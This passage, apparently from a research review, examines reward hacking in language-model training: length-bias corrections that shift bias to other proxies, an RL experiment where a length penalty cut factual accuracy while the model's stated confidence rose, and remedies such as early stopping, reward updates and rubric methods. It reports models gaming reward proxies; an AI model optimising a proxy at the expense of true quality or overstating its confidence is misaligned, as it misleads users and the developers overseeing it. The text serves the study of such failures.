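Length bias ended up stronger than before in three of the four recent models on AlpacaEval, where it now favoured shorter responses, and in all four on GSM8K, where it favoured longer ones. If scores and lengths were normally distributed, the response that Skywork-Qwen-0.6B scores highest out of 64 on AlpacaEval would go from about 0.2 standard deviations longer than average to about 0.5 standard deviations shorter.

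The effect on quality was mostly small. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, but no other model's changed by more than 0.6 points. Fein and colleagues' method of removing the length direction from the hidden state worked better and reduced the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval in all five models. But this method can fail on unfamiliar data. Fein and colleagues found that it raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation with length on RewardBench 2 from 0.369 to 0.441.

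Optimisation can also shift to a different proxy. In a reinforcement learning experiment, *Reward Bias Substitution* subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens on average and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Sycophancy did not change significantly. The experiment did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused the change, so the evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for how it did so.

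The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed evaluation set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true reward is known. Developers need to examine the outputs that optimisation produces and measure proxies other than the one they corrected. The paper surveys 30 published corrections, and none comes with enough information to rule out a shift to another proxy. Developers would need to run the same checks after deleting a latent for length from a sparse reward model.

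### Possible remedies

One reply to the omission argument is to optimise less. In the worked example, stopping once the unused effort runs out gives a true value of 3.91, close to the maximum. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the reward keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best stopping point the hacking threshold. It also shows that true quality may also fall from the start or fall before it rises, so a developer needs an independent measure of quality.

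A penalty for moving too far from the original outputs doesn't avoid this difficulty. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reinforcement learning experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Tien and colleagues penalised robots for leaving the range of the training data, and the robots did even worse because they could also exploit errors in the penalty. More preference data increases the achievable gain only slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 100 to 10,000 raises it by about 40%.

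Another remedy is to update the reward as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a reward with only a few attributes can keep improving the true value if, at each point, the reward covers the attributes where an extra unit of resources would do the most good. In the example, suppose a developer stops at a = b = 5 and c = 2, and switches to a reward for b and c. Moving one unit from a to c raises the true value from 3.91 to 4.09. If the developer then switches to a reward for a and c, moving one unit from b to c raises the true value to its maximum of 4.16.

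This guarantee requires small steps between updates and an optimiser that wastes no resources. The person must also know how much every attribute matters at each point, including attributes the reward leaves out. In practice, new feedback may not be enough. Tien and colleagues collected preferences on the robots' latest behaviour and updated the reward 50 times, but the robots still performed poorly.

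Current methods update rubrics in a similar way. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to errors the model makes during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the model never optimises the same short list for long. Throughout training, the reward still omits any attribute that nobody has listed.

The remaining option is to cover more attributes. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training. Even one well-chosen feature can make a large difference. In Tien and colleagues' scratching task, more data, larger networks and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed, but adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch greatly improved performance.

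But adding criteria can also bring proxies back. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of rubrics in which criteria that rewarded the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. Responses that met more of these criteria tended to be longer, so a rubric can reward length even if none of its criteria are about length.
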